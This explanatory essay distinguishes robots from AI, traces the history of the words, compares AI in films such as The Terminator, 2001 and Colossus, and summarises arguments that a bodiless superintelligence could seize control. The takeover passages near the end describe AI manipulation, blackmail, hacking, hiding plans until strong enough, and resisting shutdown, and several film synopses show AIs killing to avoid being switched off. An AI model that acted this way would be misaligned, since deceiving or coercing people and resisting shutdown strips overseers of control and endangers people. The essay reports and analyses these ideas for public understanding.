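# Robots and artificial intelligence in public debate: how they are confused, and whether an AI needs a body to do harm

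## What robots, androids and AI systems are

Artificial intelligence and robotics are separate branches of engineering that films, news pictures and everyday speech often treat as one. An AI system is software that does tasks that require thought when people do them, such as reasoning, planning or using language. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves or applies force in them. Some robots run AI software, but many do not, and much AI software is not used in robots. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. Its introduction for general readers, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts the human-like robots of science fiction with the actual range of AI, which includes Google's search algorithms.

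The confusion over words matters to the question of whether an AI with no machinery of its own could do serious harm, and whether it could do so only through people. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as machinery, so the terms need careful definition.

### Robots and androids

Engineers have an agreed definition of a robot. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the glossary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines it as a programmed mechanism with powered parts and "a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. Autonomy here means doing the intended task on the basis of sensing and the machine's current state, without human intervention. The definition doesn't require a human shape or anything one would call thought. The welding arm in a car factory qualifies. ISO describes an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable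 manipulator with at least three programmable axes, and gives the welding gun as an example of a tool that fits on the end. The draft of the next edition keeps the same definition of a robot.

AI is one possible component of a robot. ISO gives perception, reasoning and planning algorithms as examples of "robotic technology", the practical knowledge used to build robots and especially to make them more autonomous. A robot includes its control system, both hardware and software. Every robot therefore contains some programming, but it may be only a stored list of positions.

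An android is a robot built to look human. "Humanoid" is a looser word for a machine with a roughly human shape that nobody would mistake for a person. In current science fiction, however, "android" almost always means an artificial human made of organic material, according to the SF Encyclopedia.

### AI systems and agents

Course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, give two definitions of AI, neither of which requires a body. One, with a link to the website of the computer scientist John McCarthy, refers to intelligent machines, "especially intelligent computer programs". The other, from David Poole and Alan Mackworth, who wrote a widely used textbook, describes AI as the study of "computational agents that act intelligently".

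Arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the term "agent", which broadly means a system that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The usual definition comes from the chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on that environment through actuators. A person has eyes and ears as sensors, and hands, legs and a voice as actuators. A robot might have cameras and infrared range finders as sensors, and motors as actuators. A program receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by displaying text on a screen, writing files and sending packets.

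Russell and Norvig call the history of everything an agent has perceived so far its percept sequence. A function, *f*: *P*\* → *A*, assigns to each possible sequence in *P*\* an action from the set *A* of actions open to the agent. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it occupies and whether there is dirt there, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. One possible function makes it suck if the square is dirty and otherwise go to the other square. Russell and Norvig distinguish this function, which is an abstract description of behaviour, from the agent program, which is a concrete implementation running on some physical system. The same function would describe a real vacuum cleaner and a simulated one.

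An AI with no actuators at all, in this sense, could not act on the world. It could not display text, send data, or write a file that any person or program reads, although it would still use electricity and give off heat. Nobody runs a chatbot this way, because it would be useless. People who ask whether an AI "without a body" is dangerous must therefore be using "body" in a narrower sense than "actuators".

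In the narrower sense, a physical actuator is a device that moves matter, such as a motor, valve or robot arm. Engineers use the term in much the same way. ISO defines a robot actuator as a power mechanism that converts electrical, hydraulic, pneumatic or other energy into motion. Many systems have both physical and non-physical actuators. Russell and Norvig give the example of an automated taxi, whose actuators include the steering, accelerator and brake, and also a display or synthetic voice for talking to passengers. The public question of whether an AI needs a body to do harm concerns systems that have a display and a network connection but no physical actuators.

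Poole and Mackworth, in *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, point out that an agent controls only the messages it sends to its actuators. A robot's controller sends a command that makes a motor turn, and a chatbot sends text that appears on a screen. Both are program outputs, and they differ in what receives them. A network packet can go to a mailbox or to the controller of a pump. Whether a program has a physical actuator therefore depends partly on what it is connected to, which can change while the program stays the same.

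Poole and Mackworth call an agent "embodied" only if it has a physical body, and define a robot as an artificial embodied agent with a purpose. An embodied system senses and acts through its body. A chatbot runs on physical computers, but it does not use them to move things. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, from the 2023 edition of their book, they also describe a semi-autonomous agent, which works with a person who may supply its observations and carry out the task. Their example of an agent that perceives and acts through people is a diagnostic system that gives advice. Such a system can change what happens to a patient without touching anyone, if somebody follows its advice.

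### Mind and body as separate properties

A machine can have a robot body, AI, both or neither, and there is a familiar example of each.

| | Little or no AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **No robot body** | An electric kettle | A chatbot |
| **Robot body** | A welding arm that repeats a stored path | A humanoid run by a learned model |

Chatbots are the systems that pictures most often misrepresent. AI Myths' *AI = shiny humanoid robots*, part of a website on misconceptions about AI, objects to stock images of robots at keyboards because chatbots are computer programs and have no hands. The welding arm, by contrast, has a great deal of force and almost no judgement. A person programs the path, and the controller drives the joints along it.

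The humanoid combines a robot body with a learned model. A learned model is software that gets its behaviour from training on examples, whereas older control software followed rules that a programmer wrote. It can turn camera images and a spoken request into motor commands. The human shape is incidental, so a driverless taxi belongs in the same category, although few people would call it a robot.

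The table includes the kettle for completeness, but it is a less clear case than it looks. A kettle that switches itself off at the boil senses something and acts on it, much like a thermostat, which *Agents Situated in Environments* counts as an agent with its designer's preferences built in. Russell and Norvig discuss the same difficulty using a pocket calculator. It could be described as an agent that chooses to display "4" when it perceives "2 + 2 =", but that would hardly help anyone understand it. They regard the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a sharp division of the world into agents and everything else. The columns of the table are likewise ends of a scale.

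A body does not make a machine's task harder or its range of action wider. Russell and Norvig compare a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt with a program that searches internet news for its users and sells advertising. The robot works under constant lighting and can only accept or reject each part, while the program's environment is much richer.

One more case, teleoperation, does not fit the table. A person controls the robot from a distance, so a human mind directs a machine body. ISO calls a remotely operated manipulator a "robotic device" rather than a robot in the full sense, because it lacks some of the defining characteristics. In everyday speech, people call both "robots". This looser usage can mislead anyone watching a demonstration, because a humanoid that folds laundry under a hidden operator's control can look just like one that does so under its own software. A film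 of it is therefore weak evidence of how capable the software is.

### How the words came together

Stories of artificial servants are much older than the words "robot" and "android". According to SF Encyclopedia's *Robots*, Hephaestus builds three-legged machines that attend the gods in the *Iliad*, and Aristotle later saw them as a possible replacement for slaves. "Android" is the older of the two words. According to the word history *robot / android* (2025), it had appeared in English by 1657, in a translated book on magic, where it referred to a figure that the medieval scholar Albertus Magnus had allegedly made. An 1819 encyclopedia used it for a human figure moved by springs.

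"Robot" in its present sense dates from 1920, when the Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote the play *R.U.R.* The word comes from *robota*, meaning forced labour. Čapek's brother Josef suggested it, a story that Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022) traces to a 1933 newspaper article. The play opened in Prague in 1921 and in New York in 1922.

The play's robots are made of artificial living tissue, not metal. In the English version, Capek (1923), *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a physiologist named Rossum discovers a substance that behaves like living matter but has a different chemistry, and begins forming organs, bones and nerves from it. A younger Rossum, an engineer, then reduces the human design to what work requires. The factory sells the robots by the thousand as the cheapest labour available, until they revolt and leave one human alive. Jerz (1999), *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*,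 a web guide to the play, notes the factory's vats and kneading troughs and likens its products to genetic engineering.

Audiences seem to have pictured the robots as machines almost from the start. In a March 1922 summary, which *robot / android* reprints, the critic Edward Moore already wrote of "mechanical men". The staging may have encouraged this, since a note in the English text gives most of the robots expressionless faces and "absolute mechanical precision" of movement. In a June 1935 newspaper column, translated as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996), Čapek protested that his robots were made by chemistry. He refused all responsibility for the idea that life, love or rebellion could awaken in cogwheels, but he also conceded defeat. By then people were also using the word for machines with no human shape, as Londoners did for automatic traffic signals in 1930.

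The term "artificial intelligence" has a separate origin. In August 1955, four researchers asked for support for a summer study at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that researchers could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It listed seven topics: automatic computers, programming a computer to use language, networks of artificial neurons, the size of calculations, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creative thinking. None of them is about robots. The four researchers had a computer in mind, and they thought the main obstacle was writing good enough programs for it.

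The word "robot" was later applied to software as well. Merriam-Webster's *Bot* dates the short form to 1969. In the early 1990s programmers were using "robot" for programs that fetch web pages automatically, some of which visited sites whose owners did not want them. As a remedy, Koster (1994), in *ANNOUNCE*, presented a simple text file to guide robots away from parts of a website. In The Web Robots Pages, Martijn Koster warns that names such as "spider" and "wanderer" give the false impression that the robot itself moves, when it is a single piece of software requesting documents from elsewhere. American Heritage Dictionary's *bot* (2022) lists two kinds of software first and "a robot" last, as an informal sense. Textbooks still differ on whether to call software agents robots, with Russell and Norvig accepting "software robots" and Poole and Mackworth preferring simply "agents".

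### The questions in dispute

Writers disagree about whether the danger lies in a machine's mind or its body. Those who place it in the mind worry about misaligned systems, which pursue goals other than those their makers or users intended, and above all about a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Others reply that a program without a body depends on people at every step. A third group thinks the pressing danger comes from machines that have bodies, such as autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision.

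Much of this disagreement depends on whether an AI without physical actuators would need people to carry out any harm, or could send messages directly to machinery. Another question is whether confusing robots with AI matters. Skynet, the program behind the killing machines of the *Terminator* films, might mislead the public about the risk, or it might be a crude picture of something worth worrying about.

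## How The Terminator, The Matrix and other films join a program to a robot body

Skynet, the villain of *The Terminator* (1984), is a military computer network that nobody in the film sees. The poster shows the android played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, which Skynet sends to do the killing. Other films about AI also pair a program with machinery, though in different ways, and a few have no robots.

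| Film | Where the program runs | What it acts through | Why it turns on people | Which people help it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2* (1991) | US military computers | Nuclear missiles, later robots | It regards people as a threat, and they try to shut it down | Officials and engineers who give it control of weapons; later, captive labourers |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | The machines' own computers | Agents inside a simulation, Sentinels outside it | It won a war long ago and uses people for energy | Cypher, a rebel who changes sides |
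| "The Second Renaissance", in *The Animatrix* (2003) | Individual robots | Their bodies, later factories and armies | Owners and governments try to destroy them | Human sympathisers |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | A spaceship's computer | Doors, life support and a pod with mechanical arms | The crew plan to disconnect it | Nobody knowingly |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | A sealed computer complex in a mountain | Nuclear missiles, and orders backed by threats | It takes its order to prevent war literally | Almost everyone, under duress |
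| *I, Robot* (2004) | A robot manufacturer's central computer | Household robots on a network | It reinterprets a rule against harming people | The firm that sells the robots and the customers who buy them |
| *Her* (2013) | Customers' computers and handheld devices | Speech and email | It does not | A volunteer who lends it her body |
| *Mission: Impossible* (2023 and 2025) | Networks around the world | False data and imitated voices, later nuclear weapons | It wants to survive and to rule | Gabriel, hired killers and a cult |

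### Skynet and the Terminators

In the first Terminator film, Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, says the American military had new defence computers, "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". The computers came to see everyone, not only the enemy, as a threat and started a nuclear war. Machines then rounded up the survivors. Reason's *The Terminator*, a magazine review of the film, gives the same order, with the nuclear arsenal first and the robots second.

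In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, a company called Cyberdyne Systems becomes the largest supplier of military computers and fits them to stealth bombers, which then fly without crews. Congress passes a funding bill, and Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997. The Terminator explains that "human decisions are removed from strategic defense," a line quoted in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026). On 29 August the network becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to shut it down. It fires missiles at Russia, expecting the Russians to fire back at the United States, and three billion people die.

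Skynet therefore does most of its killing before it has many robots. It can still act physically because people have connected it to missiles and bombers. Half of its plan is a Russian counterstrike, launched by people who know nothing of the plan. The films barely explain how a network that has just wrecked the world's industry builds an army. Reese mentions automated factories and prisoners whom the machines kept alive to load bodies, so Skynet still used human labor.

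Unlike Skynet, the Terminator has a metal skeleton under living tissue, which makes it an android, although the film calls it a cyborg. It carries its own processor and has to hunt without instructions, because Skynet does not yet exist in 1984. In the second film, the human resistance captures a Terminator of the same model, reprograms it and sends it back as a bodyguard. The only important difference between this machine and the killer in the first film is its software.

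Still, the android became the symbol of AI. Many British news outlets use it to illustrate discussions of AI safety, according to *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a December 2018 study by the Royal Society, the country's national academy of sciences. Reason reports that Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, complained in 2023 that in its early days "every article about us used the same Terminator photo". Military officials also use "Terminator" to mean the robot. Reynolds (2023), in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, quotes Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asking how America should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators". Work meant autonomous weapons, not a network controlling the missiles. People also still use "Skynet" as a name for software that gets out of control, though they seem to picture the program as the android.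 The name was most recently used in "Skynet Day", a label for an incident in July 2026.

### The Matrix and its machines

*The Matrix* is set around 2199, after humanity has lost a war against intelligent machines. The machines keep people in pods, draw energy from their bodies and feed their brains a simulation of city life in 1999. A small group of free humans breaks into the simulation to release others and meets two kinds of enemy.

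In The Matrix, the Agents are programs that police the simulation. They look like government men in dark suits, and they can take over the simulated body of anyone still connected. Shooting an Agent only drives it out of that body, and it can return in another. An Agent has no machinery inside the simulation, but it can kill because the harm reaches victims through the cable into their brains, and a person who dies in the simulation also dies in the real world.

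The Sentinels are robots that hunt the rebels' ship through tunnels in the real world, and an electromagnetic pulse disables them. They have long metal arms that trail behind a cluster of red eyes. *The Matrix* thus reverses the arrangement in *The Terminator* by giving a human face to the enemy software and making the robots look more like squid.

The machines also need a person on board the ship. Cypher, one of the rebels, agrees to betray the group's leader in return for a comfortable life back in the simulation. He wakes before the others and starts unplugging them, which kills them. The Agents could not have done this themselves because they control nothing inside the ship.

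"The Second Renaissance", a story in the animated collection *The Animatrix*, explains how the war began. The machines start out as robot servants built by people, many of them humanoid because they work in homes. In 2090 a robot called B1-66ER kills its owner and a mechanic who has come to deactivate it, and tells a court that it did not want to die. The court has it destroyed. Governments then destroy millions of other robots, and the survivors set up their own country, Zero One, whose exports ruin its competitors. The United Nations refuses it membership, blockades it and bombs it with nuclear weapons, but the machines win the war that follows. The narrator is the machines' own archive, which may be why the machines seem so reasonable.

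### Computers in charge of ships, missiles and robots

HAL 9000, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. On screen it is a calm voice and a camera lens with a red light. Two astronauts who doubt its reliability shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting it, and HAL reads their lips through the window. It uses a pod to kill one of them in space, switches off the life support of three hibernating crew members, and refuses to let the last astronaut, Dave Bowman, back into the ship. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and pulls out HAL's memory modules.

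HAL says that the mission is too important for the crew to jeopardise. The sequel, *2010* (1984), adds that HAL had conflicting orders to report accurately to the crew and to hide the purpose of their voyage from them. HAL senses through the ship's cameras and moves things with the ship's machinery, so it is fair to call the ship its body, although few viewers would call HAL a robot.

*Colossus: The Forbin Project*, based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, contains no robots. The US government gives a sealed computer control of its nuclear missiles so that human error and emotion can never start a war. The computer, Colossus, discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it, too late to save a Soviet town. Colossus then rules by threat. It has its designer, Charles Forbin,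 watched day and night, and Soviet agents shoot a scientist on its orders. It announces that it was built to prevent war and has done so. Colossus controls only the missiles, but people do everything else it needs because it could destroy a city if they refused.

*I, Robot* borrows Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction, must obey people unless that breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. VIKI, the manufacturer's central computer, observes that people harm themselves with wars and pollution, and concludes that protecting humanity means ruling it and that some individuals will have to die. VIKI has no limbs, but it controls the company's new household robots, just sold to much of the country, through their network link to headquarters. One of these robots,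 Sonny, can ignore VIKI's commands and helps to destroy it.

### Programs that work through speech, data and people

The remaining two stories come closest to an AI with no physical actuators. In *Her*, a lonely writer named Theodore buys an operating system that calls itself Samantha and falls in love with it. Samantha has a voice, a camera and access to Theodore's email. It sends a collection of his letters to a publisher, who agrees to make a book of them. When it wants physical contact, it finds a woman willing to stand in as its body for an evening, which goes badly. Samantha also talks to thousands of other people at the same time, something no single body could do. It never rebels, but it and the other operating systems eventually leave.

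The Entity, in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), is a hostile AI with no robot body. It began as a cyberweapon and has spread through the world's networks. In the first film's opening scene, it shows a Russian submarine's crew an enemy vessel that does not exist. The crew fires a torpedo, which turns round and sinks their own submarine. Intelligence agencies start copying their records onto paper because they can no longer trust anything digital. The Entity also imitates the voice of one of Ethan Hunt's teammates to send him the wrong way.

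The Entity recruits people to do physical work. Its agent Gabriel fights, kills and steals for it in the first film, but loses its favour and in the second tries to gain control of it. By then members of a cult that follows the Entity have joined governments and armed forces, and it is taking over the nuclear powers' arsenals one by one. It still wants a human to give it access to a secure data vault in South Africa, where it could survive the war it is planning.

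### Body, motive and software

The popular picture of a killer robot combines a body, software that can plan, and a reason for turning on people. Films often supply all three, but any of them can be missing. The reprogrammed Terminator and Sonny have the body and the software without the hostility. Samantha has only the software. Colossus is hostile in effect but has no robot body. The living-tissue robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* have bodies and a grievance but run no software.

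Self-preservation is the most common motive. Skynet, HAL and B1-66ER all kill when somebody is about to switch them off. Revenge is rarer than these films' reputation suggests. The machines of "The Second Renaissance" come closest to it when their ambassador signs the human surrender and then sets off a nuclear bomb in the room. Agent Smith, the chief Agent in *The Matrix*, is driven more by disgust, and complains to a prisoner about the smell of humans.

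Colossus and VIKI, like many science fiction villains, act without malice. Each follows its instructions, or thinks it does, but uses means that the people who wrote them would never have approved. The instructions had sounded safe to those people. Whether a real system would need malice or consciousness to be dangerous is a separate question.

Loss of control is a more constant theme in these films than any one motive. The Royal Society describes an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles that found control, or the loss of it, to be a recurring motif in films about AI. In most of the stories above, people hand over control themselves. They connect Skynet and Colossus to nuclear weapons, and they bring VIKI's robots into their homes. The Entity is the main exception, because it breaks into the systems it uses. Filmmakers have imagined programs causing harm by commanding machinery directly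 and by deceiving, recruiting and threatening people, and only some of these methods require a robot. Because the films are fiction, they are not evidence of what real software could do.

### Why films give AI a body

The Royal Society offers three explanations for the human form of most fictional AI. First, people take themselves as the model of an intelligent being, so they picture gods, angels and clever machines as versions of themselves. Second, they imagine machines doing human jobs. The golden attendants in the *Iliad* replace servants, and C-3PO in *Star Wars* replaces a translator and diplomat. Third, film and television need bodies to show, and the simplest way to put a machine into a human drama is to have an actor play it.

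*The Terminator* fits this last explanation well. The idea came to its director, James Cameron, in a fever dream about a metal torso with kitchen knives dragging itself out of an explosion. He wanted to make something like a slasher film, which needs a killer who can stalk a victim, and a defence network can't do that. Arnold Schwarzenegger has only 17 lines as the Terminator, but viewers can tell what the machine is after from where it looks and what it carries. Cameron later admitted that casting him made no sense for a machine meant to pass unnoticed in a crowd, but argued that viewers don't mind such things if the scene works.

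A body also gives the heroes something to fight. Sarah Connor, the Terminator's target, crushes it in a hydraulic press, which would be no use against a network. *Terminator 3* (2003) ends with this problem. John Connor, Sarah's son, sets out to destroy Skynet's central computer and discovers that there isn't one, because the program is already running on thousands of machines around the world. The next film, *Terminator Salvation* (2009), gave Skynet a face for the first time, with Helena Bonham Carter speaking for it on a monitor. *Terminator Genisys* (2015) gave it a body, played by Matt Smith.

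The other films use substitutes for a body. VIKI appears as a woman's face made of light, and HAL has a red lens. The Agents are the most telling case, because programs in a simulation could look like anything, but *The Matrix* makes them men who can throw a punch. The Entity exists only as data, so Gabriel stands in for it and gives Tom Cruise someone to fight on top of a train.

Studios also have a financial reason to keep using robots, because they prefer to repeat what has already sold. The Royal Society quotes Lana Wachowski, a director of *The Matrix*, complaining that "movies are green-lit based on past movies". The *Terminator* series had reached its sixth film by 2019. *Colossus*, whose machine is a more realistic computer housed in a mountain, took about $300,000 at the box office, against $78 million for *The Terminator*. This is only one comparison, and the two films differ in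 much besides the robot, but it is unlikely to have encouraged producers to make another film like *Colossus*.

A program played by an actor takes on traits of the actor's body. One is sex, which the Royal Society notes filmmakers tend to exaggerate, with muscular, aggressive males such as the Terminator and conventionally beautiful females such as Ava, the android in *Ex Machina* (2014). An actor is also in one place at a time and can be hurt. Viewers learn to expect the same of AI, although a program can run in many places at once.

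Prose writers have less need to give an AI a body. The Royal Society points to a "notable sub-genre" of stories about AI without one, and its main examples are all from print. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, people worship the system that keeps them alive, until it fails. The computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) takes on several personalities, male and female, and Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels imagine a society governed by benevolent machine Minds. Some films also do without a body, such as *Alphaville* (1965), in which a computer rules a city. But HAL and Samantha both depend on an actor's memorable voice performance.

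### How often fiction gives AI a body

Counts of humanoid machines in fiction are harder to find than examples. The Royal Society, working with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, reported a "strong tendency" towards them. It drew its conclusions from four workshops in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 experts, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. The finding is the judgement of well-informed people about the English-speaking West, particularly Britain, and is not backed by a sample or a percentage.

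*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 115 fictional AIs from works published between 1912 and 2019. The researchers chose them with seven specialists from the association of Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan. They found it impractical to survey robots and AI separately, because fiction contains robots without bodies and AIs with them. Two experts rated each AI on qualities such as language, learning, connection to a network, physical presence and human shape, using a five-step scale from 0 to 1. An animal-shaped machine, for instance, scored 0.25 for human shape. A clustering method then sorted the AIs into four groups by the similarity of their scores.

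| Group | Number of AIs | Average physical presence | Average human shape | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | 0.97 | 0.89 | Astro Boy |
| Buddy | 26 | 0.93 | 0.06 | HAL 9000 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.61 | 0.43 | Skynet |
| Machine | 18 | 0.94 | 0.17 | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

The human group is the largest, at 40 per cent, and its members most often do housework. The buddy group is mainly intelligent vehicles and equipment that work alongside people, often in the military. Infrastructure AIs run buildings and other facilities over a network, and machine AIs are inflexible devices with little intelligence.

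Physical presence is much more common than human shape. Weighted by group size, the averages across all 115 AIs are about 0.88 for physical presence and about 0.49 for human shape. Writers nearly always give an AI some physical form, but it is often a spaceship, a car or a building. Osawa and colleagues also found that, in these stories, physical presence was associated with lower intelligence and human shape with higher intelligence.

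These figures are weak evidence about cinema, because only seven of the 115 AIs first appeared in films, while 93 came from novels, 12 from comics and three from plays. The sample was also not random. The specialists looked for variety and originality, and when a work contained several AIs they chose the most unusual one, which probably lowered the share of ordinary humanoids. Popular films might well contain more androids, but checking that would require a separate count.

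The infrastructure group is the newest. Its earliest member is a telephone network in Shin'ichi Hoshi's *Voice Net* (1970), and it accounts for 11 of the 29 works dated 1996 or later, more than any other group. Osawa and colleagues give the number of works after 1995 as 37 in one place and 29 in another, so the size of the shift toward infrastructure is uncertain. The shift itself is plausible, since writers could hardly imagine an AI spread over a network before networks existed.

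Japanese fiction also tends to give AI a physical form, but more often as a friend or a tool. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced the workshop findings, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat. Tetsujin-28, another Japanese favourite, is a giant remote-controlled robot with no mind of its own. Nearly half of Osawa and colleagues' sample was Japanese. The human group in that sample had the highest average score for friendliness, 0.84, although the differences between groups on that measure were not statistically significant.

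## The view that the danger lies in the mind and needs no body

Some of the best-known writers on AI risk think that the killer robots in films draw attention to the wrong danger. They worry about a misaligned superintelligence and consider whether it has a body a minor question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). The computer scientist Stuart Russell followed with *Human Compatible* (2019), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, gives the shortest version on its web page *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, where it writes that a misaligned superhuman intelligence "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection" to cause trouble.

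### From intelligence to control

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Control over the world comes mainly from intelligence.
2. An AI may come to exceed human beings in intelligence.
3. Its goals may conflict with theirs.
4. A network connection would give it enough ways to pursue those goals.
5. It could therefore take control without a robot body.

The Future of Life Institute argues that intelligence brings control, and gives the example of tigers, which people control by being smarter, not stronger. Bostrom observes that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, and that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. Russell calls this "the gorilla problem", a phrase that the NZ Herald quotes from *Human Compatible*. Tegmark makes the point more cheerfully when he writes that "everything we love about civilization is a product of intelligence",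 a line that opens the institute's introduction to AI.

In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines an observer of prehistoric life who is used to claws, shells and venom. The observer would have dismissed early humans, who were soft and had none of these. Their bodies could not produce enough heat to melt metal, and their fingers were far too big to handle DNA, yet their descendants built nuclear weapons and edited genes. Yudkowsky then questions the assumption that an AI could do nothing interesting over the internet "unless a human programmer builds it a robot body".

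Russell's argument about misaligned goals starts from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article based on his book, he argues that nobody can specify such an objective completely and correctly. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to please its sponsor. It finds that the surest way to do so is to turn the sponsor into "a grinning idiot". If it were still too weak to overcome resistance, it might hide the idea until it was stronger.

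Yudkowsky and Soares explain why greater intelligence would not correct a bad goal. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of their book's online supplement, divides the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards an outcome. Predictions can be tested against what happens. Suppose an AI thinks an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and its trainers reward it with the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Honestly reporting 80 per cent earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the second term). Claiming certainty earns 0.8, so this rule teaches overconfidence. Rewarding the logarithm of the probability fixes this, because the average reward, 0.8 log *p* + 0.2 log(1 − *p*), is highest when *p*, the probability the AI reports for the event, is 0.8.

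Good predictors therefore tend to converge on the same answers, but good steerers can pursue different outcomes, just as two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, it shows that any efficient pursuer of outcomes can be described by a set of probabilities and a utility function, which ranks outcomes and the trade-offs between them. The probabilities can be right or wrong, but the theorem doesn't restrict what the utility function favours.

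### What a network connection offers

The institute says that a superintelligence might use an internet connection to outsmart financial markets, out-invent human researchers, out-manipulate human leaders and develop weapons that people cannot understand. These activities need very different amounts of physical help.

Trading needs the least physical action, since an order to buy shares is only a message. Yudkowsky and Soares note that anyone who usually knew substantially better than the stock market could get rich very quickly, and they infer from the absence of such people that almost nobody does. Even Warren Buffett's $12 billion gain on Bank of America over six years came from being right about a single company. An AI would have to predict better than all the other traders, many of whom have AI of their own, and its larger purchases would raise the prices it paid. Manipulating a leader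 also takes only words, but the leader's subordinates then have to act.

Some research, such as proving a theorem, needs no laboratory. But Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that predicting the physical world often means running experiments, and that a researcher may discover halfway through building the apparatus that it needs stronger magnets. A person or machine has to do that physical work. Most weapons also have to be physically made. An AI could complete a computer virus by writing it, but someone would have to produce a new pathogen from its design.

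The institute argues that even if robots were physically impossible, a superintelligent and very rich AI could pay or manipulate many people "to unwittingly do its bidding". A supplier who would never join a plot, for example, might still fill an order that looked ordinary. In another part of the supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI could blackmail people or simply ask for help, and compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They think a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough.

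Their real examples are much milder. When OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, many of them demanded it back, and a language model once caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. These cases show that software can win loyalty and gather a crowd without trying to, but they are poor evidence that an AI could keep people working for months on a project that would harm them.

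*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of one of Bostrom's chapters, lists six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Hacking is important because an AI might use it to reach machinery directly, without a human helper. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so a program that could outdo any single hacker would not qualify.

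None of these writers claims that a superintelligence would avoid robots. Yudkowsky and Soares think that software holds back today's robots more than hardware does, and that an AI could take them over by hacking or by deceiving people. They add that companies might well put AIs in charge of robot fleets without prompting. In their book's scenario, as *If anyone builds it everyone dies, another semi-outsider* summarises it, the AI starts with fraud, theft and biolabs, and builds robotic workers only after a pandemic has broken human institutions. The argument is about what an AI would need at the start. Whether it could ever do without human labour is a separate question.

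### Consciousness, evil and robots

The institute gives "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind" as an example of a typical bad headline. Articles like this usually carry a picture of an armed robot and suggest that machines will become conscious or evil and rise up. The institute finds three misconceptions in them.

The institute considers consciousness interesting in its own right but irrelevant to the risk. Whether a driverless car has subjective experience makes no difference to a pedestrian it hits. The institute also argues that a machine can have goals without feelings, which people sometimes deny. It gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, whose behaviour is easiest to explain as an attempt to hit a target.

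The fear that AI will be evil is another misconception. The institute worries that a competent AI could do harm without malice, as people do when they flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, Chen (2014) contrasts the "evil robot overlord" with Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligence whose only goal is more paper clips.

The films are more accurate on this point than the institute's account of the headlines suggests. Colossus and VIKI act without malice, and Skynet attacks when its panicked operators try to shut it down. Russell expects much the same of a real superintelligence, which makes this part of Skynet's story more plausible than its metal skeletons. A machine cannot achieve its objective if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent this whatever the objective is, even if it does not fear death. The psychologist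 Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun had argued that machines will not seek power or self-preservation unless people build such drives in. Russell answers that these drives will arise anyway as subgoals.

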